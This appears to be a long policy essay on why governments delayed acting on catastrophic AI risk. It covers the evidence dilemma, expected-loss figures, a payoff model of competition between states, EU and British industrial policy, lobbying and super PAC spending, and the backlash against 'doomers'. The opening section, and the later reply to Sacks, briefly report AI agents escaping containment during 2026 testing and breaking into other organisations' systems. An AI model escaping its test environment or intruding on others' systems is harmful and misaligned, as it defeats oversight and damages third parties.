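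Other critics say that events have made the essay outdated. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptical computer scientists once named the signs that would alarm them, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and solving famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that many sceptics simply ask for a new sign. The containment failures of 2026 partly fit the essay, which expected testing to catch bad behaviour while the stakes were low. They came to light during testing, but the agents also broke into other organisations' systems.

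oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it concerns the readers and leaves the argument untouched.

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a sudden break, for example through recursive self-improvement. Whether officials should rely on it therefore depends a good deal on whether such a break is near. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things that need better evidence.

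### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists, because AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

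A government might consider requiring every developer to prove that its models cannot help anyone make a pathogen. If the models would be little help anyway, the rule wastes money and makes the next warning less believable. If they would help, a government that waits for proof of the danger may not act until after an attack. The usual response is to run more tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

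The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them. Parliament can repeal a useless rule, even if slowly, but nobody can reverse mass deaths. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records three speakers arguing that a failure with superintelligence would be irreversible. The argument is sound if the danger is real, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

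The 2025 report describes two kinds of rule that ease the dilemma. The first sets in advance what new evidence of danger would make a safeguard compulsory, so officials who disagree about the future can still agree on what would change their minds. The second requires developers to give evidence of safety before release, which moves the burden of proof from the government to the company. The thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul would have been a step towards the first kind, but governments let that plan lapse within nine months.

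### A worked example

American agencies that write safety rules value each death they prevent at around $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. About 330 million people live in the United States, so on this scale their lives are worth about $3,300 trillion. Multiplying that total by the chance that AI kills everyone gives the expected loss. The last column uses Jones's figure of about $85,000 for yearly GDP per person.

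| Chance of everyone's death | Expected loss | Loss per person | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33 trillion | $100,000 | 118% |
| 0.1% | $3.3 trillion | $10,000 | 12% |
| 0.01% | $330 billion | $1,000 | 1.2% |

Even the lowest estimate, a loss of $330 billion, is 33,000 times the American testing centre's yearly budget of $10 million. By the same arithmetic, that budget is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by just three in a billion.

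An official would accept the population figure and the government's own figure for the value of a life, but the probability is doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Extinction through AI has no past cases and no exact model, so every estimate is a judgement, and these judgements often differ by a factor of ten or more.

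The right amount to spend also differs from the expected loss because the spending might not work. Jones's model starts from a 1 per cent risk over about ten years and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, and without counting future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP.

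Those startling results are less robust than they look. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. It is also zero in the main version of the model if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, even though the table puts the expected loss at $3.3 trillion. At that lower risk, the first dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety, compared with roughly three dollars' worth at 1 per cent. Jones assumed these rates of return because nobody has measured them, and a cheap precaution such as testing might do far better.

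The size of the loss is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. An official who distrusts both the estimated probability and the proposed remedy can decline to act on a very large expected loss without making an arithmetic error.

Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Jones concedes that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount. But people could see the Covid deaths, so they didn't have to trust a forecast.

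### Did the gap narrow before policy moved?

If the gap between researchers' evidence and officials' standards held policy back, it should have narrowed before policy changed. In 2023 it narrowed only in part. No government could point to a catastrophe or a near miss, and surveys published afterwards show that experts remained divided. Officials also had no better access to the companies' evidence, since many developers had still not opened their strongest models to the British institute by April 2024. But ministers could now try ChatGPT for themselves, and the statement on extinction in May put the claim into one sentence without technical terms. Officials seem to have relied on the standing of signatories such as Hinton and Bengio, much as Haas's account of epistemic communities would predict, while the evidence itself stayed roughly the same.

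The gap between researchers' evidence and officials' standards does not easily explain the policy retreat of 2025. Evidence was growing that year. The first full edition of the international report came out, and companies could not rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons. Yet the United States dropped its reporting rule, one of the few ways officials could see what companies knew.

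The return of AI dangers to American policy in 2026 fits this explanation better. By February, according to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Trump's order in June dealt only with hacking. Loss of control returned in the September accord, after that summer's incidents. Each danger therefore returned roughly when recorded evidence of it became available. But security agencies were also ready to deal with hacking, and that would have produced the same sequence.

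Disagreement also cannot account for inaction on measures that both sides support. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as such measures, and note that no concrete federal action had followed on any of them. They blame the government's difficulty in passing and carrying out ordinary laws.

This explanation is weakest on differences between countries, because most of the public evidence is international. Officials in Washington and Brussels could read the same reports in 2025. Yet that July, the White House published an action plan that imposed no duties on AI developers, and the EU published a code that covers both loss of control and self-improvement.

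## Do industrial policy and competition between states explain the delay?

The evidence alone cannot explain why Washington and Brussels chose opposite policies in 2025. Competition may be part of the explanation. A government that restricts its AI companies may lose investment, jobs and strategic influence to governments that don't, while other countries share any safety benefits. This would explain why governments delayed binding rules, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they ignored catastrophic AI risk before 2023.

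### Why each government might wait for the others

The argument has five steps.

1. Governments want AI companies and data centres, and the strategic weight that comes with them.
2. Restrictions on the most capable models seem to threaten these immediately, because companies can build elsewhere and rivals can catch up.
3. A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would cross borders. If one country makes it less likely, every country gains, including those that did nothing.
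4. The gain comes years later, and nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen.
5. Each government therefore does better by leaving the restrictions to others, and all of them wait.

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to restrict the most powerful models. A country that does so loses 3 points in investment and influence. It also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and that reduction is worth 2 points to each country. The table gives each country's total.

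| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not restrict** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B restricts, A gets 1 point by restricting and 2 by not restricting. If B does not restrict, A loses 1 point by restricting and gets 0 by not restricting. A therefore does better by not restricting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had restricted. This happens whenever a country gives up more by restricting than it gains from its own restriction (2 points) but less than it gains when both restrict (4 points).

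The problem is worse when the benefits of restriction arrive late. If ministers count a benefit ten years away at half its value, each restriction is worth only 1 point to each country. When both countries restrict, each then ends up with −1, so they would reject a treaty even if they were sure everyone would obey it.

### Where the model is too simple

The points are invented, and other reasonable numbers change the prediction. A large country would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. If American officials valued the safety from their own restrictions at 4 points, restricting would be their better choice whatever China did. Even a small chance of everyone dying is a very large expected loss to Americans alone. Waiting for other countries therefore makes sense for the United States mainly if officials doubt the estimated probability of catastrophe or doubt that restrictions would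 prevent it. This means the incentive argument depends partly on the dispute about evidence.

Safety may also depend on the least careful country. If an escaped model can do harm from anywhere, one country's restrictions might achieve nothing until the other restricts too. Suppose restricting takes 3 points from a country, and each country gains 4 points if both restrict and nothing otherwise. A country that restricts alone loses 3 points, but if it expects the other to restrict, it does better by restricting too, ending with 1 point instead of 0. Mistrust is then the obstacle, and a treaty with reliable inspections could remove it. With the original numbers, each country would be tempted to cheat even on a partner it trusted.

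The table also includes only one kind of restriction, but real restrictions vary greatly in the burden they impose. Testing an AI model for a month is far less burdensome than halting its development. If testing took away 1 point and still added 2, each country would test without waiting for the others. The payoff model therefore predicts that governments will adopt light measures early and burdensome ones late or never, which is close to what happened after 2023.

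Treating a country as a single player overlooks how the costs and benefits of a rule are divided within it. A few companies bear most of the cost while the whole population shares the benefit, so the companies have more reason to lobby. Countries also differ in how much they could lose from such rules. African governments with catch-up strategies, for example, have no frontier developers to restrict.

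### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The clearest early case came less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, as the EU was finishing negotiations on its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story. Under their proposal, there would be no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

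Germany, France and Italy argued that the AI Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, because the risks lay in the uses (Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). All three had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, which attributed the danger of catastrophe to the capabilities of the models themselves.

France and Germany each had a foundation model company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies pressed their governments to keep the rules light. Compliance costs would have weighed more on them than on Google or Microsoft, so the governments could believe that strict rules would protect the American lead. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that the EU AI Act would be a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

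The three governments failed to keep binding duties for general-purpose models out of the December 2023 deal, which also set heavier duties for models that carry systemic risk. But their idea survived in part, because companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The European Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Industrial interests therefore softened and slowed the law in this case but did not stop it.

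### Britain's plan for growth

Britain's case is harder to classify. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped the previous government prepare the Bletchley summit. The resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, January 2025) made 50 recommendations. Ministers promised to take all of them forward, with slight reservations about two (Taylor Wessing, *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, 2025), neither of which concerned safety.

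Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The plan called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research by 2030, special zones for data centres, and "national champions" in the most important parts of the industry. It recommended that every regulator publish a yearly report on how it had helped AI-driven growth. If that failed, ministers might create a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to override other regulators' rules for pilot products. Clifford judged that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much.

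Up to this point the plan fits the incentive argument closely, and Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation" rules an advantage over more regulated countries. But in recommendation 23 he asked the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute and to decide quickly how to regulate frontier models. He also argued that having companies at the frontier would give Britain influence over the safety of future AI, so in his view industrial policy could serve safety as well as growth.

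The recommendation came with the condition that any frontier rules give top priority to "preserving the capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up. This helps to explain why ministers kept funding the institute but still have not introduced the frontier law. The institute's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill, so a strict law might lead Britain to lose the access that made its testing body useful. The government later rejected compulsory testing because it similarly feared losing access to new models.

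### Investment in Paris, postponement in Brussels

Leaders announced large investments in early 2025, just as they were dropping safety measures. On 21 January, the day after President Trump repealed Biden's AI order, executives from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Around the Paris summit three weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set out a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU.

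These announcements help to explain why the hosts changed the subject, but they explain less well why governments dropped the risk thresholds they had promised at Seoul. Thresholds would have applied directly to perhaps a dozen developers, while most of the investment announced in France came from funds and companies that wanted to build data centres. France could have welcomed the investors and still published proposals on thresholds.

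In the EU, the pressure for growth affected legislation. On the day von der Leyen spoke in Paris, the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August as planned. But in November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the law that later delayed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

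The postponed high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses, such as banks and manufacturers, that build or use AI for decisions about people. The rules that stayed on schedule apply mainly to a few American developers. Self-interest may therefore have helped the part of the Act that deals with catastrophe, because its costs fall mostly on foreign companies, whereas the same rules in the United States would fall mostly on domestic ones. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, since Britain also has few frontier developers of its own and has passed no such law.

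### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies now spend much more on influencing Washington than they did in 2025. The table uses disclosures reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no), a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article; *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026); and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

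| Company | Period | Federal lobbying | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.22 million | Nearly double a year earlier |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $3.53 million | Nearly triple a year earlier |
| Google | January–June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | January–June 2026 | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | The most of any Big Tech company |
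| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million | Up 61%, from about $4.7 million |

The last three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Not all the industry's spending concerns safety rules. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 companies and their trade groups in the first quarter, but that total includes social media companies with other concerns. The totals also don't separate money spent opposing rules from money spent asking for them.

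Campaign spending is larger, and its aims are easier to identify. It comes mostly from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

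The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million out of $50.7 million for all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little to show that the industry could remove the subject from politics.

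Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) observes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs won safe races, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Donors noticed the poor results. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes a New York Times report that Brockman would not fulfil the couple's promise of $50 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

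This money is a poor explanation for the American retreat of 2025, because Trump repealed Biden's order seven months before Leading the Future existed, and lobbying grew fastest in 2026, when Congress was considering stricter bills. Companies seem to have been responding to the threat of regulation, and their influence probably did more to weaken later measures than to start the retreat. In the Bores race, the side that wanted rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, contrary to the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, made to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

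### Companies that now ask for rules

The leading companies have changed their public position more than once. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (Krugman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the most advanced work. Amodei wanted every American frontier company regulated because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

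Amodei was describing the payoff table with companies in place of countries. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. A rule that slows everyone removes that penalty, but only within the United States. American companies would still have to compete with Chinese ones, so the two governments would face the problem instead.

Earle (2026) reports in the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the paper. Earle describes the $40 million as a gift to a super PAC, but Sledge writes that Anthropic's gifts went to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend them on elections.

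The suspicion that AI rules protect established companies is reasonable for some rules and weak for others. If every model needed government approval, a start-up might not be able to afford the lawyers that a large company could. But California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, so its costs fall on the established companies. Anthropic's motives may also be mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors believe.

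Washington did not adopt Amodei's proposal. Two weeks after Krugman wrote, the White House reached the voluntary accord with six companies. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Some of the companies that would have to obey binding rules asked for them and did not get them, which suggests that company resistance was not the only obstacle.

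### How the race can justify testing

The race with China was part of the remaining obstacle. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once an administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose slowing AI down as strategically dangerous. According to Mills (2026) in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, Trump reasoned this way in September 2026, when he dismissed talk of extinction and cited an American lead of about a year.

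Yet the same government expanded testing that year, and the race gave it reasons to. A country that tests its own models learns which ones could attack its power grid and can repair the weak points before an enemy finds them. Testing foreign models shows it how far behind its rivals are, and the American centre has spent much of its effort on Chinese models. Tests also help officials judge which models spies would most want to steal. The trap in the payoff table doesn't apply to testing for security, because the country that pays for the tests keeps most of these benefits and has no reason to wait for others to act.

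The June order covers models only for their hacking ability, which fits this reasoning well. In Britain, Clifford's plan made a milder version of the same argument by calling the AI Safety Institute a growing source of international influence. Some companies also see safety as good for business. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the signing of the accord.

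Competition supports only some of the catastrophic framing, however, because it gives officials a reason to find out what a model can do but little reason to stop it. A result that would alarm a safety regulator, such as exceptional skill at breaking into networks, may make the model more attractive to an intelligence agency. Security agencies also tend to keep their results secret, as the White House did with its testing framework, and secrecy makes it harder for other countries to build the trust that joint restrictions would need.

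### Delay, or only the voluntary form?

The incentive to protect industry explains little of the delay before 2023. In 2016 the researchers who wrote to the White House were mostly asking for research money, which the government could provide without sacrificing any industry. Officials said they left the danger aside because general AI was decades away.

The incentive fits the record since 2023 much better. Governments quickly agreed to declarations, institutes and tests by invitation, which demanded little of their industries. But they dropped the Seoul thresholds, shortened the American review period from a reported 90 days to 30 and left British frontier legislation unwritten, all measures that would have given someone the power to delay a model. Competition therefore explains much of the delay in binding rules, and why the measures governments adopted in the meantime were voluntary.

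The policy was also voluntary partly because a president cannot write statutes and Congress rarely passes them. But in 2023 Biden required reports from developers without a new law. Trump's officials asked for promises instead in 2026, so the voluntary form was at least partly a choice.

California fits the incentive argument least well, since it is home to most of the leading American developers and was among the first to impose binding rules on them. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, so it may have passed because the burden was small. The bills now before Congress and the California legislature are a harder test. Several would let officials block a model or limit research while the race with China continues, and the burden would fall on American companies. If lawmakers pass one of them without a matching promise from Beijing, the incentive to wait was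 weaker than the payoff table suggests.

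## Did the backlash against "doomerism" set the framing back?

Competition gave governments a reason to avoid burdensome rules, and from 2023 opponents of those rules used the word "doomer" to dismiss the people asking for them. "Doomerism" is a hostile label for the view that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. The label probably affected the form of American policy more than its direction. It became common in Washington in 2025, the year American policy retreated, but the backlash was even louder in September 2026, when President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" two weeks before the White House reached a safety accord with six companies.

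### How the label spread

Internet forums in the 2000s used "doomer" for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, later used it against people who worried about AI. This loose online movement began in 2022. Its name parodies effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and whose donors fund much of the research on AI risk. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the start-up Extropic. Accelerationists thought slowing AI was more dangerous than building it.

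Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" took these ideas to a wider audience in October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed his order on AI. Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note, dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". He lists existential risk among the ideas he opposes, and argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He is right that delay can lead to deaths too, but he never weighs them against the chance of a catastrophe.

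A month later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had links to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many investors concluded that doomers had almost destroyed a valuable company over a fantasy. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about safety or the pace of development, but by then the investors' explanation had already spread.

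The label reached the White House with David Sacks, the investor and podcast host who advised Trump on AI during his first year back in office. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Sacks helped to build a policy that treated China, and not catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Vice President Vance had already mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Sacks's own attacks came over six months:

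- In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong".
- In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they cover. Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay that 404 Media quotes.
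- In November he blamed dislike of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.
- In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported.

Sacks left the White House soon afterwards but stayed close to Trump as co-chair of the president's science council. That September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company was moving too fast. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

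These attacks combine four objections that need separate answers. Many people who hold one of them reject the others.

### "The forecasts are wrong"

Sacks made this case carefully in the August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. He wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he saw leading models scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising. Fortune (2025) described a wider loss of faith that month, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a leap.

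The argument tests an observable prediction of a theory, which most attacks on doomers don't do. It also gives a reason for comfort, since several equal rivals can check one another and no single system can dominate.

But take-off is only one route to catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a capable model, even if it isn't ahead of the others, and five equally capable models offer five chances to find a weak safeguard. The evidence also came from a period when people still did most AI research, whereas the take-off theory is about what happens once AI systems do it. It weakens predictions of take-off by the middle of 2025 but has little bearing on later years. Sacks himself wrote that the situation "could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), and a year later AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

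Trump dismissed the risk more crudely in September 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang put him on speakerphone at a conference in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Huang. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". Yet Huang supported some precautions, praising Coxon's "great courage" and saying that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control.

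### "The talk serves big companies"

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story about a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support for moral reasons and bootleggers support because it removes their legal competition. Andreessen compared sincere doomers to the Baptists and large AI companies to the bootleggers, since new rules would burden smaller rivals more. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Sacks cast Anthropic as the bootlegger and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

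Company leaders did help create the language of doom. When Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a week of violence, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Huang suspects that alarm about AI and cybersecurity is a sales technique. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said, though his company, Nvidia, has its own stake in keeping customers calm.

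The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Interested parties would be expected to say such things, so the behaviour of other companies is better evidence. If talk of doom benefited large AI companies in general, Meta and Nvidia would have reason to join in, but they have mostly done the opposite. Lawmakers can also spare small developers, as California did in SB 53. The regulatory capture objection can help lawmakers write better rules, but it has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

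In November 2026, people who fear AI catastrophe made much the same charge against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

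Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three supporting charges. Anthropic, it argues:

- presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage;
- dropped its promises to pause on its own from its safety policy in February 2026;
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is much the same as a complaint outside reviewers had made in July about Anthropic and three rivals. The third is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic caused the wave of state regulation. In California, the company sought amendments that softened SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed SB 53 a year later.

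About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include both Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects extinction if development continues. Both could sign because the statement only requires them to believe that Anthropic contradicts itself, not that self-improving AI is dangerous. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people distrust Anthropic, but poor evidence that they agree about catastrophe.

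### "It distracts from present harms"

The people who make this objection usually want more regulation, unlike Sacks and Andreessen. They include the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and responds to it.

The best argument for the objection, published in The Wire Science, is that a company sacrifices far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by repairing harms it already causes. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which from 1953 responded to evidence of a present harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, point to a future harm instead, a trick that even the nuclear industry never tried. If ministers have limited time for AI, the time they spend on extinction leaves less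 for problems such as biased hiring systems.

*Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a reason to keep some attention on catastrophe, but whether that attention comes at the expense of other problems is a question for experiments.

The most thorough test is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and recorded 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

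Participants in the three main treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

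The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
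| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, and in the first experiment a little more worried about immediate harms too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. In all groups of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

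This is strong evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which hearing about doom makes the public forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate both dangers highly, but a minister who gives an afternoon to one subject has less time for others. Hoes worded the claim carefully in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that the debate about long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

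Government actions give the objection some support. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias in 2025 but kept its tests for dangerous abilities, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems while its rules for the most powerful models took effect on time. But Britain made fraud and child abuse part of the institute's work in the same announcement, and European businesses had lobbied against the postponed rules. Trump revoked Biden's provisions on civil rights and on catastrophic risk in the same order, which is hard to explain as distraction.

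### "A small network has too much influence"

The best-known version of this objection appeared in *Politico* in October 2023. The article covered the Horizon fellowships, through which Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the fellows' salaries came from a donor with firm views on AI and ties to leading AI companies. Members of Congress were writing AI bills at the time, and their constituents had no easy way to learn who paid the staff.

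Journalists on the right have since extended the charge. Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back the groups that warn about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the conservative student paper the *Stanford Review*, described a premeditated campaign for a government-ordered slowdown, run through political committees, foundations, research groups and advocates.

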